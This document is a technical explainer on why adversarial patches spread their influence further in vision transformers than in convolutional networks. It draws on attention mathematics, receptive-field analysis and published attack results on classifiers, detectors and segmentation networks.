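Dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before softmax divides every advantage by $T$. With $T=2$, an advantage of 10 becomes 5, and the weight falls from 99% to 43%. Gu and colleagues proposed this as a defense and report that it made a vision transformer harder to fool with little loss of clean accuracy. It does not guarantee safety, because a patch that obtained an advantage of 20 would still have a weight of 99%.

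### Why a convolution filter can't do the same

A convolution also computes a weighted sum, $y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,h_j$, but its weights depend only on the offset between the two positions. If the patch changes $h_c$ to $h_c'$, the output changes by

$$y_i'-y_i=w_{c-i}\,(h_c'-h_c).$$

In a convolution, the patch can't change the weights, so each clean neighbour contributes the same amount to the sum as before. The patch can outweigh those contributions but can't reduce them. A later nonlinear step may still set the result to zero, so a convolutional network can also lose clean evidence within the patch's reach.

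The convolution's own weakness is that its output is a sum with no fixed ceiling, so a patch that produces a very large $h_c'$ produces a large change in $y_i$. An attention head's output before its final learned matrix is an average, so it can't lie outside the range of the values that go into it. Within that range, a patch can still replace other evidence.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, made the contrast exact. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For a fixed linear map, including a convolution, this factor is the matrix's largest singular value and does not depend on the image. Dot-product self-attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The reason is visible when each token is a single number $x_j$ and the score is $a\,x_i x_j$. Their derivatives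 then give, for the output $f_i$ of a clean token,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_c}=\alpha_{ic}\,\big[\,1+a\,x_i\,(x_c-f_i)\,\big],$$

where $\alpha_{ic}$ is the current weight on token $c$. The 1 in the brackets is the effect through the value. The rest is the effect through the weight, and it grows with the size of the tokens and the distance between them.

Normalisation bounds the tokens of a vision transformer, so self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that this constant is at most proportional to $\sqrt n$ for $n$ tokens of limited size. In two language models, the measured sensitivity grew only like $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text, but like $\sqrt n$ on specially constructed inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) shows that the sensitivity around a given input depends heavily on how the attention weights are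 distributed. A defender therefore can't infer the worst case from ordinary images.

MLP-Mixer helps to separate the effect of a patch's reach from the effect of reweighting. Like a transformer, it cuts the image into squares and mixes all positions in its first block, but it uses learned matrices instead of attention. A patch therefore reaches every position at once without changing the mixing weights. Gu and colleagues found MLP-Mixer about as hard to fool as a ResNet and harder to fool than the transformers they tested. This suggests that reweighting matters more than reach, although the models also differ in other ways.

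### When one key can draw nearly every query

The derivation above concerns one query. To affect the whole image strongly, the corrupted key must match many queries at once, which would be impossible if the queries pointed in different directions. Lovisotto and colleagues used artificial data to study when one key can match many queries. Each token is a vector of $d_k$ random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Its query is $-w$ times the token and its key is $w$ times the token. The attacker may change every entry of one token by up to $\varepsilon$, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more.

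They found that the smallest sufficient $\varepsilon$ falls as $w$, $d_k$ or $\mu$ increases. A short calculation shows why. Moving each entry of the corrupted token by $\varepsilon$ towards the queries raises its score with query $j$ by

$$\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m=1}^{d_k}x_{jm}\;\approx\;w^2\varepsilon\,\big(\mu\sqrt{d_k}+\xi_j\big),$$

where $x_{jm}$ is entry $m$ of token $j$ and $\xi_j$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

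- **Larger projection weights.** The gain grows with the square of $w$, because the weights enlarge both the query and the key.
- **More dimensions.** Small changes in many entries add up. Scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ removes only part of the growth, and a factor of $\sqrt{d_k}$ remains.
- **Off-centre inputs.** If $\mu=0$, only $\xi_j$ is left, which is negative for half of the queries. The key then gains with some queries what it loses with others. If $\mu$ is well above 0, nearly every query gains.

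For $w=1$, $\mu=1$ and $d_k=64$, an average gain of 10 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.25, slightly more than one standard deviation of the token's entries. With $d_k=256$, half that $\varepsilon$ is enough.

When the inputs are off-centre, the queries form one cluster and the keys another. The distance between the two centres is $2w|\mu|$ in each dimension, while the spread within each cluster is $w$. From a distant key, all queries lie in roughly the same direction, so a single move can bring the key closer to all of them. When the clusters overlap, no single move can do this.

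Lovisotto and colleagues argue that trained vision transformers meet all three conditions. The dimension of the keys is large by design. Normalisation layers with a learned offset feed off-centre inputs to self-attention, and separate offsets for queries and keys have a similar effect. To measure the size of the weights, they calculated the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the product of the query and key matrices, which is the largest factor by which this product can lengthen a vector. ViT-B is the base-size model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, DeiT-B has the same design but was trained differently, and DETR is an object detector that applies a transformer to the output of a convolutional network.

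| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR encoder, random weights | DETR encoder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

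In both ViT-B and DeiT-B, training increased the value most in the first layer, where the corrupted token still comes directly from the attacker's pixels. Training multiplied the first-layer value by about 76 in ViT-B and by more than 200 in DeiT-B.

The figures show that large scores are possible, but they don't show that a patch can produce them. The largest singular value describes only the most favourable direction, and a patch may be unable to push its token that way. The values also don't rank the models by vulnerability, since DeiT-B has the larger value in all six layers but ViT-B lost more accuracy in the same authors' attacks. Both models date from 2020, and some later transformers limit the scores directly by normalising queries and keys before taking the dot product. *SpecFormer* (2024) instead penalises large singular values during training.

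Whether one token can draw most of the attention from every query also depends on the form of attention. Kim and colleagues base the score on the negative squared distance between query and key, and prove that this version has a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share one projection matrix. With this score, a key can't score highest for every query simply by having a large norm, though a key in the middle of a tight cluster of queries still could. In deformable attention, the network selects only a few keys for each query. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that no key is common to all queries in this design, so one token can't capture them all, but it also cites a later attack that steers which keys are selected.

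### Through the later layers to the label

After the first attention layer, the corrupted values have entered every token, but each token also retains its own content through the residual connection, the addition at the end of the layer:

$$z_i'=z_i+\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z))_i .$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention and LN is layer normalisation. Even if the patch captured every head completely, $z_i$ would remain in the sum. Capturing one head has a smaller effect, because each of ViT-B's 12 heads supplies only 64 of the 768 numbers that a learned matrix combines into the output.

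From the second layer on, the simple equation no longer holds, because every query, key and value may have changed. The change in a head's output becomes

$$o_i'-o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}'\,(v_j'-v_j)+\sum_j(\alpha_{ij}'-\alpha_{ij})\,v_j ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ij}'$ are the weights before and after the attack. The patch now acts on token $i$ directly, through the corrupted token, and indirectly, through all the tokens it altered in the layer before. A defense that discards the patch's own tokens must therefore do so before the first attention layer. Afterward, traces of the patch remain in the others.

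A toy model shows how repeated mixing behaves. Leave out the learned matrices, the normalisation and the network that processes each token separately. Let each layer add to every token an average of all tokens, with weight $\alpha$ on the corrupted token and the rest shared equally among the others. After $L$ layers, the corrupted token's share of the content of any other token is

$$\alpha\,(1-2^{-L}).$$

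With equal weights, $\alpha$ is about 0.5%, and the patch's share rises from 0.25% after one layer to 0.5% after twelve. With $\alpha=50\%$ it rises from 25% to 50%, and with $\alpha=99\%$ from about 50% to 99%. Adding layers without changing $\alpha$ therefore weakens the residual connection's protection, but never raises the patch's share above $\alpha$. To dominate the other tokens in this model, the patch needs high weights in several layers.

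In a real network, the learned matrices and the per-token networks may shrink or amplify the patch's contribution relative to the toy model. Attention to the patch can also grow from layer to layer. The first layer adds part of the corrupted value to every token, which changes every query in the second layer, and if a query moves towards the patch's key, the patch's score advantage grows. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of attacked images in all twelve layers of a vision transformer and found that the patch's key still received a large share of the attention in the last layer. Patches optimised against a single layer were usually weaker than those optimised against all layers together, and the most vulnerable layer differed between models.

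A patch affects ViT-B's predicted label through the class token, which takes in information from the other tokens in each of the twelve layers. The patch therefore has twelve opportunities to influence the class token directly, besides the indirect routes through other tokens. In the first layer, the class token's query is learned and is the same for every image. The classifier uses only the class token's output from the last layer, so an attacker doesn't need to make every query attend to the patch. In experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues, targeting only the class token's attention usually worked better than targeting the attention of all tokens. In models that average the final tokens instead, the patch must shift the average, and tokens that it changed only slightly dilute its effect.

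Observations of attacked models broadly agree with this account. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the attention maps of DeiT-S, a smaller relative of DeiT-B, under two attacks. Slight changes to every pixel left the maps almost the same in all the layers shown, while an attack on one square out of 196 altered them markedly. Gu and colleagues go further and state that the weight on the attacked token comes close to 1 and the others close to 0. They support this with attention maps and gradients but give no table of weights, and it is unlikely to be true of every head. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defense, still explains patch attacks by inflated attention to the patch's token.

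*DRIFT* (2026) measured the share of attention a patch received in a related system, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The patch region made up 3.5% of one camera's 256 image tokens. In the clean scene, it received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to those 256 tokens. In the first three steps of a failed attempt to grasp the bowl, it received between 28% and 33%. If all other scores were equal, a score advantage of about 2.5 for each patch token would be enough to produce such a share. However, the figures are averages over all layers and heads, so they could equally come from a few heads that attended almost entirely to the patch and many that it hardly affected.

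## Measuring how strongly distant features change

A share of attention doesn't reveal how much the tokens outside a patch change. To measure this directly, a researcher runs the network on the clean image $x$ and again on the patched image $x'$, then compares the features at every position and layer. Write $h_i^{\ell}(x)$ for the feature or token at position $i$ in layer $\ell$. Its relative change is

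$$\delta_i^{\ell}=\frac{\lVert h_i^{\ell}(x')-h_i^{\ell}(x)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_j\lVert h_j^{\ell}(x)\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the typical length of a clean feature in that layer, so $\delta$ can be compared across layers whose features differ in length. The researcher then averages $\delta$ over positions at similar distances from the patch's edge and draws one curve per layer. In a convolutional network, the curve must drop to zero where the patch's reach ends. With global attention, the patch can affect every position from the first layer on, so only the height of the curve is informative.

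The patch's position limits which distances the curve can cover. On a 224-pixel image, the centre of a 16 by 16 square can be at most about 125 pixels from a 32-pixel patch in the middle, but up to about 260 pixels from one in a corner. Where the label comes from averaged features, it also helps to multiply the change by the classifier's weights, because some large changes leave every class score the same.

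Comparing three kinds of patch content helps separate the causes of change. A blank patch, filled with the average colour, mainly removes what was there. A random patch adds strong texture that is not tuned to the network. An optimised patch has pixels tuned to the network by an attacker. All three can reach the same features, so any difference between their curves comes from the content. A patch tuned to change the label may leave distant features nearly untouched if changing nearby ones is enough, so it is useful to also test a patch tuned to maximise the distant change. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on the change that the best possible patch could cause.

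### The effective receptive field

Measuring with gradients takes less computation. The derivative of a feature with respect to a pixel is the change in the feature per unit of a very small change in the pixel. Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels for which this derivative is not negligible. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the central position of the output and to 0 everywhere else, then propagate it back to the pixels. The result depends on the image as well as the weights, so they average over many runs. Le and Borji use the same term for the ordinary receptive field, which is every pixel that could affect a feature, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable.

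Influence concentrates at the centre because more paths through the network start there. With filters three positions wide and all weights equal to 1, the numbers of paths from each pixel to one output along a single dimension are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three. After 20 layers, the outermost pixel has one path to the output and the central pixel has about 377 million. Xiang and colleagues base their remark about the weak effect of off-centre patches on this path count.

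Divided by their total, these counts are the probabilities of a sum of $n$ independent random steps, one for each layer. By the central limit theorem they approach a bell curve as $n$ grows. For filters of width $k$ with equal weights, Luo and colleagues obtain its standard deviation:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

The effective field therefore widens with the square root of depth, while the full field widens in proportion to depth. For filters of width 3 that move one pixel at a time, the formula gives these values.

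| Layers | Receptive field | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Share of the field's width within $2\sigma$ of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 pixels | 1.8 pixels | 66% |
| 20 | 41 pixels | 3.7 pixels | 36% |
| 80 | 161 pixels | 7.3 pixels | 18% |

With random weights, the same argument applies to the variance of the gradient. In such networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective width grew roughly as $n^{0.56}$ and its ratio to the full width shrank as $n^{-0.43}$, close to the predicted exponents of 0.5 and −0.5. They counted a pixel as effective if its gradient exceeded 4.55% of the central pixel's, and a different cutoff would give a different width. Larger strides and dilated filters widen the effective field, and skip connections narrow it.

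Training also widens the effective field. In a ResNet that labels each region of a street scene, the full field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels before training to almost 150 after. That is still only about 7% of the full field's area. These networks date from 2016 or earlier, but *MFil-Mamba* (2026), a paper on a newer type of image classifier, still shows a highly localised effective field for ResNet-50. It also maps two transformers: DeiT-S, whose field covers the whole image and peaks in the middle, and Swin-T, which uses windowed attention and has a local field.

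### Local predictions in ResNet-50

The effective field describes the effect of tiny changes to ordinary images, while the case study by Xiang and colleagues shows how optimised patches change the local predictions of ResNet-50. They attacked the 5,000 ImageNet images and the complete validation sets of CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every patch covered 3% of the pixels. For each image, they optimised the patch for 500 steps at each of five random positions and kept the most damaging result.

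| Dataset | Wrong local predictions, clean | Wrong local predictions, attacked | Increase in points | Wrong labels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 24.5 | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 41.1 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 40.0 | 95.5% |

The attack removed a larger share of the correct local predictions on ImageNet (61%) than on ImageNette (49%) or CIFAR-10 (55%). The increase was still smaller on ImageNet because only 40.1% of the local predictions there were correct before the attack.

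On a 224-pixel image, such a patch is about 39 pixels wide. If the image is divided into a 7 by 7 grid to match the final feature map, the patch overlaps at most nine of the 49 cells. But on ImageNette the number of correct local predictions fell by about 20, from 41 or 42 to 21, so the patch must have changed the predictions at many positions it didn't cover. It didn't change them all, although all 49 features have the patch in or very near their receptive fields. Features within the patch's reach can therefore respond very differently, even in the same network.

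The gap between wrong local predictions and wrong labels is widest on ImageNette. It arises because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. Replacing the average with a simple vote wouldn't necessarily keep the label correct, because the 28 wrong positions on an ImageNette image might all be assigned the same class.

The case study is a limited measure of spread. Xiang and colleagues didn't break the local predictions down by distance from the patch. They optimised the patches to change the label, so other patches might disturb more positions. And since they drew the ImageNet images at random, the 99.9% includes images that ResNet-50 would have mislabelled anyway.

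### Attention distance

For transformers, many studies report attention distance, the average distance between a query's square and the squares it attends to. For one head it is

$$D=\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert ,$$

where $p_i$ is the location of square $i$ in pixels, $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight and $N$ the number of squares. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 224-pixel image would have a distance of just under 120 pixels.

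Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this distance over 5,000 images. In large vision transformers trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, the two lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global. When trained only on ImageNet, the two largest models did not learn local heads in the lowest layers, but the smaller ViT-B/32 did. Each model had the same architecture, and so the same reach, with both training sets.

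Raghu and colleagues also computed effective receptive fields for both types of network. The ResNet's were small and grew gradually. The transformer's were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through the network, but each token still depended most strongly on its own square. This was mainly due to the residual connections. When they measured the output of the later attention layers before the residual was added, the token's own square no longer dominated. In a model with a class token, the other tokens could still be matched to their own squares in the last layer. In a model trained with average pooling, this link was weaker, and a single final token could classify an image about as well as all tokens together. A patch might therefore alter distant tokens more in models trained with average pooling, but Raghu and colleagues didn't test adversarial patches.

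Later measurements show that the progression from local to global attention depends on how a model is trained. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer transformers on ImageNet with two current methods that need no labels. The first was the DINOv3 recipe, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Attention was most local around layer 11 and then broadened. When the researchers started with a shallow network and inserted layers during training, the local phase came earlier, at layers 3 to 6. The second method, the masked autoencoder, trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Here attention alternated between broad and narrow in a cycle that repeated every four layers, but only when layers were added during training. The researchers trained these models themselves, so attention in the released DINOv3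 encoders may differ.

Training also changes the effective field. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) used gradients to compare trained transformers with an untrained one. The fields widened from layer to layer in the trained models but hardly widened in the untrained one, even though attention connected the same positions in both.

In some current encoders, distance from the patch predicts poorly where global information is stored. *RADIO1D* (2026) examined SigLIP2, which learns by matching images to captions, and found three tokens, at the same positions in every image, that summarise the whole image. Each alone predicted the ImageNet class far better than a typical token did. In DINOv3, by contrast, tokens strongly resembled their neighbours. If a patch altered SigLIP2's three summary tokens and little else, the change would be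 clear in a map of $\delta$ at every position but barely visible in a curve averaged over distance.

### Aimless and adversarial changes to the same squares

Gu and colleagues compared the effects of ordinary image corruption and adversarial patches on the same networks. They paired DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18, and trained both models in each pair on ImageNet with identical settings. The paired models had similar clean accuracy, with 79.9% for DeiT-small and 78.8% for ResNet50, and 72.2% for DeiT-tiny and 69.4% for ResNet18.

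Identical settings matter because training choices alone can change a network's vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, a patch fooled a ResNet18 with weight standardisation, which rescales the filter weights, on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation raised this to 71.1%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Group normalisation also extends a patch's reach, which may partly explain the increase, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

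For the main comparison, Gu and colleagues used images that both models in a pair classified correctly. In one test, they damaged randomly chosen squares of 16 by 16 pixels with 15 common types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. In the other, they replaced one to four squares, aligned with DeiT's token grid, with adversarial content optimised for up to 10,000 steps. The fooling rate is the share of images that the model then mislabelled.

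| Change to the 196 squares | ResNet50 | DeiT-small | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| 3 adversarial | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
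| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |

The transformers withstood corrupted squares better than the ResNets did, but they were much more vulnerable to adversarial squares. In DeiT-small, each of the 32 corrupted squares could affect every token from the first layer, just as a single adversarial square could. Corrupting 16% of the image fooled the model on 1.8% of the images, while an adversarial square covering 0.5% of the image fooled it on 61.5%. Reach can't explain this difference, because the corrupted squares had at least as much reach as the adversarial one. However, corrupted squares keep some of their original content, so this test is milder than one with a blank or random patch.

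Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, based on mostly visual evidence. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace where the final attention comes from. DeiT gave less attention to corrupted squares that covered the main object, and more to adversarial ones. Corrupted squares in the background did distract its attention slightly, as the appendix shows. In ResNet, the feature maps of corrupted images looked almost the same as those of clean ones, which suggests that the network processed the corrupted squares like any others.

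DeiT was more vulnerable partly because the patch was aligned with its grid. When the patch could lie anywhere, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than for ResNet50. Successful attacks on the transformers also needed fewer optimisation steps, with an average of 294 for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet50. For the smaller pair, the averages were 65 for the transformer and 342 for the convolutional network.

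The patch's position mattered for the ResNets but hardly for the transformers. A patch near the centre fooled a ResNet far more often than one near the edge, even in a set of images whose main objects were in the corners. The effective receptive field explains this better than reach does, since a patch anywhere in the image can reach all or nearly all of ResNet-50's final features. A pixel near the centre of the image lies close to the middle of many more features' fields than a corner pixel does. Gu and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that central pixels can affect more of the network's units.

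Results for other architectures also show that wide reach does not always mean strong influence. One adversarial square fooled MLP-Mixer, which mixes all positions without attention, on 31.4% of images, close to the 30.6% for ResNet50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small. Swin was about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks. LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, fell between the convolutional networks and DeiT.

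For the deviation of a token from its clean state, Gu and colleagues give a formula but no measured values:

$$d_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,x_j-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^{*}\,x_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{*}$ are the weights in the clean image and $\alpha_{ij}$ those under attack. Both sums contain the same tokens $x_j$, so the formula covers the change in the weights but not the change in the patch's own token. They state that smoothing the attention with a temperature reduces this deviation. That holds when most of the attention goes to the patch and the temperature is moderate, but not in general. If a head gives 90% of its weight to one useful token in the clean image, a very high temperature spreads the weight almost evenly and moves the output far from its clean state even without a patch. In their tests, smoothing helped DeiT and LeViT but made little difference to Swin, whose windows already limit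 each token's influence.

### Why attention maps and gradients can mislead

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A large weight on a short value vector has little effect, and so does a shift of attention towards a value close to the average of the others. Single tokens can also receive large weights without any attack. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a head in SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, in which every square sends about a third of its attention to the same square. Someone who looked only at the attention map might mistake that square for an adversarial patch.

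Attention maps also omit the rest of the layer, including the residual connections and the small network that processes each token separately. In the transformers that Raghu and colleagues studied, the residual connections kept tokens local. The class token hardly changed in the first few layers of those models, but later layers changed it quickly, mostly through the small network. A patch could therefore receive little attention and still have a large effect if these networks amplify its contribution.

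Gradients account for every part of the network but describe only the effects of very small changes. This limitation matters most for the path through the attention weights, where Lovisotto and colleagues measured gradients typically about 20 times smaller than those through the values. Their figure is a median over tokens and heads for one ordinary image, so individual heads may differ considerably. It can also understate the weights' influence when attention scores change a lot. If a corrupted token starts with the same score as 196 others, raising its score by 10 would increase its share of the attention from 0.5% to 99%, but extrapolating from the gradient gives only about 5.6%.

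The same problem affects gradient measurements made after an attack, because softmax is also nearly flat once a token dominates. Gu and colleagues computed how much of the total gradient with respect to the pixels fell inside a 16 by 16 adversarial patch, which covers 0.51% of the image. For the true class, the share was 1.98% in DeiT-small, nearly four times the patch's share of the area, and 0.42% in ResNet50, slightly less than its share of the area. The comparison supports their claim that the patch attracts more attention in DeiT, but the 1.98% doesn't estimate how much of the prediction the patch controls.

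Comparing the features of clean and patched images avoids this error, since the network computes the full change, but finding a strong patch is still difficult. An optimiser that follows the gradient of the usual classification loss will mostly act through the value vectors and may never produce a patch that captures the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore optimised the attention scores directly, before softmax flattens their gradient, and their attacks on transformers became stronger. A measurement of distant change in a transformer should therefore include patches from both kinds of optimisation and keep the larger result.

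## Testing what a patch does to parts of the image it does not touch

A patch on top of an object can change the prediction by hiding the object. A patch placed elsewhere leaves all of the object's pixels visible, so hiding can't explain a wrong prediction. This placement is therefore the clearest test of how far a patch's influence spreads.

The test is less clear-cut for classifiers. A classifier gives one label for the whole image, so a corner patch can change that label by producing an extreme score at its own position, without changing any feature over the object. Networks that give a separate output for each location avoid this ambiguity. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it, a semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, and an optical flow network estimates each pixel's movement between two video frames.

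For such networks, a researcher can count the remote changes directly. Let $\hat y_i(x)$ be the label at position $i$, and let $D_d$ be the set of positions more than $d$ pixels from the patch, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. The share of distant labels that change is

$$\rho(d)=\frac{1}{|D_d|}\sum_{i\in D_d}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i(x')\neq\hat y_i(x)\big].$$

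If every output has a receptive field $r$ pixels wide, $\rho(d)$ is zero once $d$ reaches $r/2$, whatever the patch contains.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare two architectures, a researcher should give the patch the same size and position in both. Because a placement may suit one architecture better than the other, the test should cover at least one corner and the centre, with patches both aligned and misaligned with the transformer's token grid.

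Comparing networks fairly requires equally strong attacks, which are hard to achieve. Using the same number of gradient steps isn't enough, so each network should face several attacks, including one designed for its architecture, and be scored by its lowest accuracy across them. The networks should also have similar accuracy on clean images and the same training data and settings.

### A small patch in the corner of a photograph

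Lovisotto and colleagues tested trained models from the public library timm on 1,000 ImageNet images. They placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top-left corner of each image, optimising a separate patch for each one. The patch covered 0.5% of the image and exactly one token of the transformers.

The basic attack took 250 gradient steps that increased the classification loss. A stronger version added momentum, so each step followed a running average of past gradients. The attention attack also tried to increase the class token's attention to the patch. Of these three attacks, only the first two were run on ResNet-50, because it has no attention. A random search, which uses no gradients, was a further baseline. The table gives the share of images each model still labelled correctly.

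| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| Random search | 70.8% | 49.8% | 57.3% |
| Gradient steps | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| Gradient steps with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| The same, plus the attention term | not applicable | 0.1% | 13.1% |

Under the strongest attack reported for each model, ResNet-50 still recognised 61% as many images as it did without a patch. DeiT-B recognised 16% as many, and ViT-B almost none. The attention term doesn't explain most of this gap, because the models already ranked in this order when all three faced the same attack with momentum. However, the experiment didn't include an attack designed specifically for ResNet-50, and such an attack might push its accuracy below 49.0%.

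Smaller patches did less damage. An 8 by 8 patch, which covers a quarter of one token, left ViT-B with 50.1% accuracy and DeiT-B with 65.3%, even when the attack used the attention term. Lovisotto and colleagues don't report whether any objects extended into the corner where the patch was. In most ImageNet photographs the object is nearer the middle, so the patch probably didn't cover it in most cases.

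### Hiding objects from a distance

A patch can also cause convolutional detectors to make errors in parts of the image it does not cover. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2, a convolutional detector whose final features have receptive fields that span the whole image. They placed a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images, covering just under 6% of the area. For each of 20 object categories, they optimised the patch to make the detector miss objects of that category, using only images in which none of those objects overlapped the patch.

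They scored the detector by mean average precision, which rates from 0 to 100 how well the detector's boxes match the true ones in each category, then averages over the categories. They ignored false detections at the patch itself so that the score would reflect missed objects elsewhere.

| Patch in the corner | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| White | 76.3 |
| Random noise | 76.2 |
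| Optimised | 55.4 |

White and noisy patches had no harmful effect, so the damage came from the adversarial patch's optimised content. The damage varied by category, with average precision falling from 83.3 to 48.0 for trains but only from 76.3 to 71.3 for dining tables.

In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues tested whether the damage depended on the size of the detector's receptive fields. They narrowed the fields by replacing the filters after the sixteenth layer with 1 by 1 filters, then retrained the detector. This time they used one patch per category for all images. The patch lowered the ordinary detector's score from 76.9 to 56.2, but the narrowed detector scored 59.6 with or without it. Narrowing the fields removed the remote effect but also lowered the score on clean images by 17 points, though the smaller filters' lower capacity may explain part of that drop.

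They also tried keeping the wide receptive fields but training the detector to rely on them less, by penalising gradients that linked a detection to features outside its box. The score on clean images stayed at 76.1, and the score under attack rose from 56.2 to 64.8. A patch outside the box could still do considerable damage, as one would expect when training penalises only gradients.

Lovisotto and colleagues ran a similar test on DETR, a detector that feeds a convolutional network's features into a transformer. They used 100 images from MS COCO, a standard detection dataset, and optimised each patch so that the detector would report background instead of objects. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, lay near the top-left corner and covered less than 0.64% of the image. They excluded boxes with more than half their area inside the patch, but kept those that overlapped it less or lay close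 to it.

| DETR's convolutional part | No patch | Ordinary loss | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

The fall from 54.4 to about 2 means that the detector missed nearly everything, including objects far from the patch. That result is for one of the four models, and the plain ResNet-50 version still scored 21.0. These scores aren't comparable with YOLOv2's, because MS COCO's version of the measure also requires more precise boxes, and the two experiments used different patches and images.

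The convolutional part lets the patch alter many tokens before the transformer receives them. To trace which tokens carried the damage, Lovisotto and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment in which they restored only the token that the attack had targeted, one of at least 625, to its clean value. For the ResNet-101 model attacked with the attention term, this raised the score to 48.9, so most of the damage had passed through that token. With patches optimised only on the ordinary loss, restoring the same token left the score at 33.4, so that damage must have passed mainly through other tokens.

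The DETR results show how far a captured token's influence can extend, but the experiment included no purely convolutional detector, so it doesn't compare attention with convolution.

### Segmentation with and without context

Segmentation networks allow a closer comparison, because researchers often add different context modules to the same convolutional network. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) compared five networks on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Four of them shared the same ResNet backbone, the part of the network that computes the features, and the fifth was DRN, which uses dilated filters.

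The attack changed only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, to try to make the network give cars and other moving objects the label of the nearest background. In one series, the altered pixels had to lie at least a given distance from every moving object. The table shows the share of the objects' pixels that the network gave the attacker's label. The clean score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

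| Network | Source of context | Clean mIoU | Any distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | backbone only | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | dilated filters | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | attention | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | pooling at several scales | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | learned links between all positions | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

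Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to attack because they use more context. The comparison between FCN and DANet suggests that context matters more than accuracy. The two networks' scores on clean images differ by one point, but at a distance of 50 pixels the attack succeeded on 2% of the pixels in FCN and 81% in DANet. PSPNet is also vulnerable although it has no attention module, so an attack can spread across the image through wide pooling as well.

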